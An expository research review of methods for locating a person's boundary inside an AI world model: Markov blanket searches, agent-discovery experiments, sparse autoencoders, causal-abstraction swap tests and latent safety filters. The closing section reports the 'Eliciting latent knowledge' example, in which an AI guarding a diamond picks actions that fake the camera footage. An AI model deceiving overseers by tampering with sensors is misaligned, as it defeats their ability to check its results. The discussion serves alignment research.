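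The new algorithm has two common solutions. In the more common one, the object is whichever balls are swinging and the environment is the balls hanging more or less still. The boundary consists of balls that briefly pick up speed in a collision, so most of the time no ball is part of it. In the other solution, the still balls are the boundary, a ball swinging on one side is the object, and a ball swinging on the other side is the environment. Beck and Ramstead observe that people also see the toy in both ways, as one pendulum or as two groups knocking into each other. But the object differs between the two solutions. It passes from the left-hand ball to the right-hand one in the first, while in the second it disappears whenever the balls on its side come to rest.

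The burning fuse was the most important test for the researchers because critics had used flames as a counterexample to blankets. They simulated 200 flames and measured fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 places along the fuse. In the best run, the algorithm labelled the flame as the object, the front and back edges of the reaction zone as the boundary, and both the burnt and unburnt stretches as environment. When one flame died partway through, the object disappeared too.

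The algorithm successfully tracks each bit of fuse as it changes from environment to boundary, then to flame, and finally back to environment. This avoids Demski's difficulty, that no fixed set of variables contains a moving agent, because the algorithm doesn't need a fixed set. Some runs converged on less sensible answers, such as treating the burnt stretch behind the flame as the object and the region that releases heat as its boundary. These answers had lower bounds, so in this case the preference for simplicity matched human judgment.

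The Lorenz attractor is a standard example of chaos, in which a single point loops around one of two lobes and switches between them unpredictably. The algorithm observes only this point and labels it "object" near the left lobe, "environment" near the right lobe and "boundary" while it crosses between them. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading this as a phase transition, in which one thing changes its identity. That describes the dynamics fairly, but the algorithm has separated two ways of moving in a system where nothing has an inside.

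The last system comes closest to biology. Particle Lenia is an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract and repel each other depending on distance. A random soup of them gathers into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Later the membrane grows rotating, flagella-like arms and the nucleus tightens. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, hoping that the parts of the cell would come out as separate ones, and the algorithm used five:

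- the disordered state;
- the simple membrane;
- the complex membrane;
- the disordered nucleus;
- the tight nucleus.

None of the five objects is the cell, and several look more like phases than entities. The algorithm gives the same membrane different labels before and after it grows arms, and the same nucleus different labels before and after it tightens. Eight particles keep changing labels as they circulate between the nucleus and the membrane.

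If the same thing happened in the household, the woman might become a different object when she fell asleep, since a sleeping body follows different rules from a waking one. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs might become a single object, because in the cradle the balls that move together always receive the same label. When the model allows only one object, its equations treat interior and environment alike, so swapping the two names fits equally well. Even in the successful fuse run, the environment's variable tracked the flame's position, while the interior's variable tracked only the heat released.

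Beck and Ramstead say that a labelled object need not have any metaphysical significance, and that good labels are useful for prediction, generalisation and compressing data. They also warn that this version of the algorithm can't be relied on for prediction. Its linear equations treat every nonlinear effect as noise, and without fresh data the label probabilities soon drift towards an uninformative average. The household AI would need labels for futures that nobody has observed. It could apply the algorithm to measurements that its world model predicts, but only if it could already read measurements of small, well-defined elements out of that model.

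### Adding requirements

A search of this kind returns the boundary that the data favour most, which need not be the one that anybody wanted. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, starts from this complaint. His subject is product design, where the surface of a cup has a job to do and the statistically most natural surface may not do it. He therefore subtracts a penalty from the algorithm's score:

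score = evidence lower bound − Σₖ λₖ vₖ

vₖ = wₖ · max(0, |φₖ − τₖ| − εₖ)

Each requirement k concerns a property φₖ that the model predicts for the boundary, such as the temperature of the outer wall. The designer chooses a target τₖ, a tolerance εₖ and a weight wₖ. The violation vₖ is zero within the tolerance and grows outside it. The multiplier λₖ starts at zero and rises while the requirement is violated, up to a ceiling.

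Possati tested this on simulated cups, each a column of 30 points with seven measurements per point. In one test, he made the data almost uninformative by giving all 30 points nearly the same readings. With requirements for an espresso cup, the algorithm put six points in the boundary in all five runs. With the same data but requirements for a travel mug, it put three points in the boundary every time. In another test, the data were informative and he changed only the target outer temperature, raising it from 25 to 80 °C in small steps. The boundary had two points for every target up to about 76 °C and eleven at 80 °C.

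Possati presents these simulations as an illustration of his theory, not as empirical validation. The code is simpler than the full method because it scores each point by its average readings over time. But the results clearly show that when the data don't determine where the boundary is, the requirements do. Possati says that in this case the requirements "constitute" the type of object. His earlier *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) treats the strength of a blanket as a matter of degree, relative to an observer and a scale of observation.

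This is harmless for a cup, because its designer may decide what the cup is for. But if a boundary is supposed to protect a person and the search runs without requirements, what counts as her interior depends on which description compresses the data best, and could change with the data or the number of allowed objects. If illness makes someone harder to predict, the search might drop her boundary first in favor of a simpler description, even though she has just as strong a claim to be left alone.

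If the search runs with requirements, the people who write them are deciding where the woman ends, and the optimiser can satisfy them in unwelcome ways. In Possati's temperature test, the boundary stayed at two points because every added point was too hot and would have increased the violation. Suppose somebody required that the woman's skin be near its normal temperature. An inflamed hand would worsen the score, and the algorithm could improve it by leaving the hand out of her boundary. The requirement would also need a variable for skin temperature, which brings back the original problem.

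### Finding agents by experiment

A sealed thermos flask may have a better blanket than a person, but it doesn't adapt to its circumstances. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use that difference to identify agents in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, they count something as an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A firm qualifies because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

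Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so it goes right. When the cheese is moved so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse learns this from repeated trials, the two percentages swap and the mouse starts going left.

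Kenton and colleagues represent this with a mechanised causal graph. It has the ordinary variables (the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese) and, for each one, a mechanism variable that stands for the rule that sets its value. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's policy, and the mechanism of the position is how slippery the ice is. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first rule changes the second.

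The procedure first finds the arrows by experiment. To test whether one variable affects another, the experimenter fixes all the rest, varies the first and watches the second. The procedure then checks the arrows between mechanisms to separate what an agent cares about for its own sake from what is merely useful to it. The mouse's policy responds to where the cheese tends to be, and would do so whatever further effects eating the cheese had. It responds to the ice only because position affects the cheese. If that link were cut, the slipperiness of the floor would no longer matter to the mouse. Only the arrow from the cheese therefore counts as "terminal".

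The second part identifies the agents from the graph. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility (something an agent is trying to affect) if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities joined by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true graph under five assumptions. These include that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule. The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables give 380 ordered pairs to test and, for each pair, 262,144 settings of the other eighteen. In the worst case that is almost 100 million combinations, before counting the choice of mechanisms. They note that more efficient procedures exist and that experiments are easy to run in software.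 The household AI would have to run them inside its world model, since nobody would let it change a woman's life to see how she adapts.

An important advantage of this approach over infiltration is that an experimenter can create disturbances, whereas infiltration can be low merely because nothing disturbs the boundary. But someone has to choose the disturbances, and the result depends on how long they wait for a response. If switching on a heater suddenly began to cool the room, an installed thermostat would carry on as before, so by this definition it isn't an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

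People pass the test, but not in every condition. In an explanation of the same theory for a wider audience, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues of the Causal Incentives Working Group say they don't use the word "agent" for a completely paralysed person, who has no way to choose an action. The definition suits their purpose of understanding goal-directed systems, but as a test of who deserves a protected boundary, it would exclude some of the people who need protection most.

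Kenton and colleagues' procedure also fails in a case directly relevant to a helpful AI. They apply it to an assistance game, in which a robot shares a human's goal but has to learn it by watching her. This breaks one of their assumptions, and the procedure assigns both her decisions and the robot's to a single agent. They hope to fix this with a different rule for grouping decisions. Under the current rule, the better the household AI succeeded in sharing the woman's goals, the less basis there would be for the procedure to separate the two of them.

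Even a correct result wouldn't contain everything in Critch's definition. It would identify the woman's decisions, which are close to his active boundary, and the information she has when she makes them, which is close to his passive boundary. It wouldn't identify her interior. MacDermott and colleagues list separation from the environment, by a cell wall or skin, as a dimension of agency in addition to adaptation.

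### Who supplies the variables?

Both parts of the procedure start from a list of variables that somebody has already chosen. Kenton and colleagues say so and give advice on choosing them. For example, it should be clear how to measure and how to change each variable, and no variable's value should logically exclude a value of another. They add that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds any agents.

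Omissions from the list also change the answer. If the list leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the procedure labels the effects as decisions. For example, if the list leaves out the movement of the woman's hand, the procedure may label the lamp she switches on as a decision. If the list leaves out what she ultimately wants, the procedure will label the last step before it as her goal.

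*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalizes this. It argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of prior commitments that the paper considers arbitrary, including where to draw the system's boundary. It also argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of somebody's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It instead sorts systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, with agency possible only in the highest. But it starts with a system that has a sensory mechanism linking the environment to internal states, so somebody must already have separated the inside from the outside. The objection may therefore be right about agency without helping to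 find a boundary.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, the most direct successor to *Discovering Agents*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study when several agents amount to one. They compare a detailed causal model with a simpler one and require that interventions on the first have matching interventions on the second. Their test case, taken from Kenton and colleagues, is the actor-critic system, a common machine learning design in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each will bring. The detailed graph contains two agents, neither of which directly maximises reward, while a coarser graph contains a single agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser graph is a valid simplification of the detailed one, so the same system contains two agents or one depending on the level of description.

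Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country may pollute. They tested whether each country behaves like a single agent with its own preferences when its citizens' preferences change. They compared predictions made on that assumption with a baseline that always predicts the original outcome. When each country adopted the median vote, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6%. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the effect their votes have on others, it reduced the error by 95%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, treating countries as agents did 9.3% worse than the baseline. A rule that protected every agent would therefore have to protect some of these countries, depending on their voting systems.

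Jørgensen and colleagues also note that any variable counts as an agent if its utility is constant, because every action is then equally good. They exclude these cases by requiring that a non-trivial agent's behaviour change in at least some circumstances. The requirement is sensible, but people had to add it by hand, as they did the simplicity principle.

The division of labour in the four methods is as follows.

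| Method | What people write | What the data fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and Ramstead | the elements to measure; the blocks and their zeros; linear dynamics; the most objects allowed; the preference for simplicity | the values of the latent variables; the matrices; the label of each element at each moment |
| Possati | a similar model, plus the requirements with their targets, tolerances and weights | the labels; the model's parameters; how hard each requirement has to push |
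| Kenton and colleagues | the variables and their mechanisms; the available interventions; the assumption that agents act optimally | the arrows; which variables are decisions or utilities; which of them belong together |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | the variables of both models; which citizens make up which country; the form of a country's preferences | a neural network that translates changes in citizens' preferences into changes in a country's |

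The last entry in the table is a small grounding map, which Jørgensen and colleagues had to train on examples even though they had written both models themselves. In every row, people also choose to measure things that already mean something to them (balls, places on a fuse, points on a cup, voters), but a trained world model doesn't come with a list of such things.

The table also has no entry for the step that connects a result to a word. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm returned numbered objects, and the researchers recognised one of them as a nucleus by looking at the coloured plots.

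## Extracting variables from a trained network

The household AI's network does have activations, the numbers its units take on while it processes an input. A boundary search could run on these if researchers could first sort them into meaningful variables, such as the state of the woman's eyes or the brightness of the lamp.

### What a network stores

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes several lines of work on world models. In one, engineers train a network to compress camera images into a state and predict how that state changes, so that an agent can use the predictions to plan. In another, researchers look for world models that form inside large networks trained to predict text, images or a robot's actions. For example, some language models store a rough map of the world, which researchers can recover by taking weighted sums of the models' activations.

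In both kinds, a single activation seldom represents just one thing. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one explanation, superposition, in which a network may represent many more features than it has units, provided only a few features are active at once.

Suppose a network has two units to represent whether the woman is asleep, whether the lamp is on and whether the kettle is boiling. It can give each fact its own direction in the plane formed by the two units' activations, with 120 degrees between directions. When only one fact holds, the direction of the activity shows which one, although neither unit tracks any single fact. When all three hold, the directions cancel out and both activations are zero.

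*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out three hypotheses about how a network might encode a concept. The concept might have its own units. It might occupy a linear subspace, so that weighted sums of the units are enough to read it. Or the network might encode it nonlinearly, so that no weighted sum recovers it. Most tools assume the linear case, but there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

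### Do the data fix the variables?

A model's latent variables are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. Disentangled latents each track a single underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018), the best-known negative result, proves that no method can learn disentangled latents from unlabelled data without inductive biases on both the models and the data. Inductive biases are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. In the paper's experiments, the training methods enforced the properties they were designed to encourage, but identifying the well-disentangled models seemed to require supervision.

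This is a serious problem for a blanket test. Take a world model with three latent numbers: e for the brightness of a lamp, p for the response of the woman's eye and v for the state of her brain, each measured from its average. At every step,

e(t+1) = noise

p(t+1) = 0.6 e(t) + 0.8 × noise

v(t+1) = 0.6 p(t) + 0.8 × noise

where each noise is a fresh, independent Gaussian number with a variance of one. Let v be the interior, p the passive boundary and e the environment, and leave out actions. The lamp affects the brain only through the eye, so infiltration is zero.

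A second network stores e and p rotated by 45 degrees:

q = (e + p)/√2

r = (e − p)/√2

Its later layers rotate them back before predicting the next camera image. The two networks therefore make the same prediction for every input, so no amount of data could favour one over the other. But the result of a boundary test changes if the second network is tested with q as the passive boundary and r as the environment. The brain's next state depends on p, which equals (q − r)/√2, so r provides information about that state that q does not. Given v and q, the next v has a variance of 0.82, which falls to 0.64 when r is also known. Infiltration is now ½ log₂(0.82/0.64), or about 0.18 bits per step, although nothing has happened to the woman.

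Requiring the latents to be independent at every moment wouldn't help. In the first network, e and p are independent Gaussian numbers with a variance of one. So are q and r in the second, because rotating a round cloud of points doesn't change its shape. Favoring fewer arrows between latents would correctly select e and p, but in the two-room house it would select the total warmth and the imbalance rather than the rooms.

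Other assumptions do fix the latents. An early result from signal processing applies to measurements that are weighted sums of independent latents. If there are as many measurements as latents and at most one latent is Gaussian, the measurements determine the latents up to their order and scale. These conditions are not enough when the mixing can be nonlinear. Causal representation learning looks for latents that correspond to causes. To handle nonlinear mixing, its theorems typically assume that the data come from several settings or experiments, each of which alters the mechanism of a single latent.

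For example, opening the window in room 1 alters the mechanism of that room alone but the mechanisms of both the scaled sum s and the difference d, so this assumption would select the rooms. If an erratic boiler heats both rooms alike, it changes the noise in s, doesn't affect d, and makes the noises in the two rooms correlated, so the same assumption would instead select s and d. What these theorems recover therefore depends on whether the disturbances in the data match the divisions that people care about. An illness might alter only the woman at first, but nightfall alters the lamp, her eyes and her brain together.

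Recoding V or P by itself doesn't affect infiltration, so a boundary definition only needs V, A, P and E recovered as four blocks, without separating the variables inside them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies this weaker goal, called block identifiability, and what it takes for a learned block to correspond to a causal concept. Block identifiability allows any mixing within the woman's brain, but not the 45-degree rotation above, which mixes the eye with the lamp.

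### Splitting activations into features

Researchers who want candidate variables from a real network often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W matrices and the constant b vectors are learned. The function σ sets most entries to zero, and in the common "TopK" design it keeps only the k largest. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and its column in W_dec is the direction it contributes to the activation. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

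If these features were the network's own variables, training the autoencoder again should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a unique counterpart in the other so as to make the average similarity as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions led to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.)

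The two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of about 33,000 features. Those for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30% of 131,000. With nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features are easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest available match in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. An older design, which penalises the total size of the entries in z, gave more consistent features than TopK.

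The features found also depend on the size of the autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by inserting features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. An autoencoder with 1,536 features had 657 with no close counterpart in one with 768. Adding such features generally improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, so it had missed some information.

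But the features of the larger autoencoders could be divided further. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of one that had 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had 2,304 components. It described each direction with about four of them and accounted for 55% of the variance. For instance, it divided a feature for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words beginning with a capital E.

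The pressure towards sparsity helps explain this. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but describing a blue square takes two active features. An autoencoder with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature at a time, so it scores better on sparsity. In the household, the same pressure could produce a single feature for "woman asleep in a dark bedroom". That feature would belong partly to V and partly to E, so assigning whole features to blocks couldn't separate V from E. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

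Later work disputes how bad the instability is. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that suitable design choices can make features consistent. They report an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features for TopK autoencoders. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none.

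Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features matter less than the stable ones. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones are active. The individual features changed from run to run, but the subspaces they spanned were largely the same, so the autoencoders often learned different axes for the same region of activation space.

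This helps a definition that needs only blocks, because if the woman's interior occupied one of these reproducible subspaces, the choice of axes within it wouldn't affect infiltration. But nobody has shown that such subspaces separate a person from her surroundings, and a single subspace could contain both.

Results also vary greatly with the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders at each of three settings on the smallest Pythia model they used. They counted a feature as stable if it had a close match in both of the other runs. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active per input, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. At 256, most features were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

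More data makes features more reproducible, but reconstruction becomes good much sooner. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on activations from 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). On Gemma 2 2B, another language model, reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. After 50 million, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features will eventually agree under four conditions, but one of these is identifiability itself, meaning that all the best solutions have the same features.

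Stability across autoencoders wouldn't be enough to show that a feature is real, because all 96 could learn a feature for "woman asleep in a dark bedroom" if that combination were common enough in the data. A sensible-sounding description is also weak evidence, since other researchers have obtained plausible descriptions of features from networks with random weights.

### When the variable isn't there

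All this assumes that the network has some version of the wanted variable. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures the share of variation the predictions explain, and 1 is perfect).

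Under Newton's laws, the next position depends on a state consisting of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network's knowledge was organised around this state. They created 100 small datasets in which the correct answers were simple functions of the state, trained the network further on each, and examined its predictions for new inputs. If the network relied on the state, its predictions should have been similar for orbits in similar states. Instead, it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

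The researchers then trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force and searched for a short formula that fitted its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the formulas didn't include the distance between the planet and its sun. When the researchers ran the same test on a comparison model that received the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

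Vafa and colleagues took networks that predicted moves in the board game Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves, which suggests that the networks had kept what they needed to predict the next move rather than the full board. A household model trained to predict camera images could similarly keep enough about the woman to predict what she will look like, but treat two very different states of her health as the same because both look like someone resting on a sofa.

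Liu and colleagues replied that the orbit result came partly from how Vafa's team had set up the training. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing initially indicated that neighbouring tokens were close together in space. Liu and colleagues fed in continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from growing. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

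When the network was given only two past positions, a weighted sum of its activations recovered the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the quantities that describe an ellipse could be recovered with an R² of about 0.998. The first network worked roughly as Newton did, from forces, and the second as Kepler did, by fitting a curve. The second predicted better over long stretches because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

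This reply shows that a variable can appear if engineers choose the right constraints. But Liu and colleagues knew they were looking for force and which constraint would favour it. Training purely for accuracy would have favoured the other network. Nobody has an equation to check against for the woman's interior. A model could predict from the clock and her habits that she gets up at seven, without ever representing whether she is sedated.

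Whether a variable counts as absent also depends on how complicated the readout is allowed to be. Force is a function of masses and positions, so a complicated enough readout could calculate it from any network that stores those accurately. The calculation would then happen in the readout, and the network's own predictions might not depend on force. Testing whether a network uses a variable therefore requires an experiment on the network's internal state.

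### Testing a proposed map by swapping states

Causal abstraction provides such an experiment. It is the kind of comparison that Jørgensen and colleagues made between two causal models, with the network as the detailed one. For a grounding map, the test could go as follows:

1. People write a simple model containing V, A, P and E, with rules that say, for example, that the woman gets up when the doorbell rings unless she is asleep.
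2. They propose an alignment map, which is a reversible function that recodes the activations of one layer as a new list of coordinates. They assign each coordinate to V, A, P or E, or leave it unused.
3. They run the network on two inputs. In the base input the woman is awake and the doorbell rings, and in the source input she is asleep in a quiet house.
4. They recode both sets of activations, copy the V coordinates from the source into the base, undo the recoding and let the network finish its prediction.
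5. They make the same swap in the simple model. It predicts that a sleeping woman stays where she is while the bell rings, and the map passes if the network predicts this too.

The share of pairs on which the two agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. People can find the map with distributed alignment search instead of guessing it. This technique finds a small subspace of the activations for each variable, usually by training a rotation until the swaps produce the right outputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the technique and uses these methods to study how a language model does sums.

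A swap test is stronger evidence than a low infiltration score because it shows that changing the supposed variable changes the network's predictions. It also requires more human input, because someone has to supply rules for how the variables behave, such as what a sleeping woman does when the doorbell rings, and know which inputs show her asleep. Critch's definition specifies which arrows between V, A, P and E are missing, but it doesn't include these rules.

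Even without such rules, one prediction follows from the missing arrows, which is that swapping only E should leave the next values of V and A unchanged. But a map that took V to be the reading of a sealed clock would also pass that test.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes that a simple model and a detailed one can agree under every matching intervention even when it is unclear where the detailed model represents each variable of the simple one. A stricter version of causal abstraction therefore requires a separate block for each variable. Even then, the map between two given models needn't be unique, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

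### Maps that can match anything

The result of a swap test depends heavily on which maps are allowed. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, the test says almost nothing. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- every layer preserves enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
- in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
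- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a map under which the network passes every swap test, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs. The map can work like an enormous lookup table. Each activation pattern identifies its input, so the map can encode which inputs went into a swap, what the algorithm would output, and which activations make the network give that output. The result resembles Newman's objection, because a structural match means little when the matching relation can be anything.

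The assumptions are fairly mild for real networks, and in the experiments even the last one proved unnecessary. One task, with only two possible answers, was to decide whether two pairs of items are either both matched or both unmatched. On this task, Sutter and colleagues used flexible nonlinear maps to reach over 80% accuracy on swap tests with a small network whose weights were still random.

A second task used Pythia language models. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, untrained models of every size the researchers tried passed 100% of the swap tests, although a model with random weights can't do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task even with full training, but the researchers could align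 the algorithm with those as well, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

This would be dangerous for a safety rule, because a nonlinear map could pass every swap test for "the woman's interior" even on a network that had learned nothing about people.

The obvious reply is to restrict the maps, and the same experiments partly support this. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps on their largest model (410 million parameters), accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Testing on new examples also exposed some of the false matches, as the nonlinear map did badly when people in the test sentences had names that weren't in the map's training data. But in other experiments the nonlinear maps generalised to new examples, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task. Sutter and colleagues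 recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the concept linearly. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Restricting the maps to linear ones isn't enough either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment in which the researchers copy a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are", and add one unit that records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. They then take a direction halfway between this unit and the direction that makes verbs plural. Swapping activations along it turns "the woman is" into "the woman are". The swap test therefore wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

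The combination works because one direction separates the inputs and the other controls the output, even if the model never connects them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that if the inputs separate cleanly enough along the first direction, some reversible linear map links it to the second. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* gives an example of a tighter restriction, which allows only linear maps that can't amplify anything. That would block the amplification used in the proof for linear maps, but it would still allow rotations, since they don't amplify anything.

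Real models have such parasite features too. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the researchers found a map that made the subject's gender control the verb, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. They also studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where the proposed variable was whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry and gives 91. Adding 18 and 11 requires no carry, so substituting its carry value into the first sum should produce 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Unlike the gender example, carrying a one is a sensible thing for the model to do.

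Two further checks suggested that the match was false. When the researchers removed the two coordinates from the model's activations, its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needed them, though the researchers caution that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They also moved activations within the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For verb agreement with a singular or plural subject, a feature the model does use, the two directions lined up.

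A map for the woman's interior could pass a swap test in the same spurious way. It could classify her as "asleep" or "awake" by how dark the bedroom is, and use an unrelated direction that controls how much she moves in the predicted scene. The swaps would work on every ordinary night in the test data. But if the AI considered a plan that would sedate her at noon in a bright kitchen, the map would classify her as awake.

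## Learning the map from labelled examples

The most direct way to build a grounding map is to learn it from labelled examples. People mark many situations as boundary violations or not, then train a component to predict those labels from the world model's internal state. They don't have to search for the woman's interior or guess how the network encodes it. A few scenes of the woman sedated in a bright kitchen at noon, labelled "asleep", would reveal a map that detects darkness instead of sleep.

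### How robots learn what to avoid

Roboticists already train safety systems in roughly this way. For collisions they can write a formula, because the distance between a robot and a wall measures how safe the robot is. They have no such formula for spilling a drink or toppling a stack of blocks. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) handles failures of this kind with a latent safety filter, which works as follows:

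1. The world model encodes camera images as a latent state z and predicts the next z for each action the robot might take.
2. A classifier ℓ learns from examples to give failures a negative score and everything else a positive one. The failure set consists of all latent states with a negative score.
3. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis finds the states from which the robot can still stay out of the failure set. It uses only futures that the world model predicts.
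4. While the robot works, the filter checks each intended action and substitutes a safer one if the action would make failure unavoidable.

In its simplest form, the third step gives every state a value:

Safety(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of Safety(f(z, a)) }

Here f(z, a) is the predicted next state after action a. The value of z is the lowest score the robot will meet from z onwards if it acts as safely as it can. Suppose a cup held level scores 2, a cup that has tipped too far to save scores 1, and a spilled drink scores −1. The level cup has a value of 2 because the robot can hold it still, but the tipping cup has a value of −1 because every action leads to a spill. The filter therefore blocks any action that would tip the cup too far, before anything spills.

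*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user choose the failure set while the robot is running. The user supplies an image of what to avoid, and every latent state whose similarity to it exceeds a calibrated threshold counts as a failure. The owner of a household robot could supply a picture of someone lying unconscious on the kitchen floor.

These filters depend on the world model's predictions, which can be too optimistic in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a filter may then miss new kinds of failure and even known ones. Conditions that the sensors don't register are a separate problem. If a hot pan and a cold pan produce identical images, no number of labels can teach the classifier to tell them apart.

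A failure set also differs from an agent's boundary because it is a region of states, whereas infiltration depends on how a state came about. The woman may be asleep because she had a long day or because of a sedative, and both can end in nearly the same latent state. Putting that state in the failure set would make ordinary sleep count as a failure. Engineers could avoid this by making z include the recent past, or by classifying changes instead of states. But the classifier would still give a single output that doesn't identify what is interior, boundary or environment, so nobody could calculate infiltration from it. The hand-written definition would be used only to instruct the people who write the labels.

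### Two reporters that fit every label

People can label only what they understand. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this may be a problem even if every label is correct. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks sequences whose forecasts look good to people. Some sequences look good because they put a fake diamond on the pedestal or a false picture in front of the camera. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the trick.

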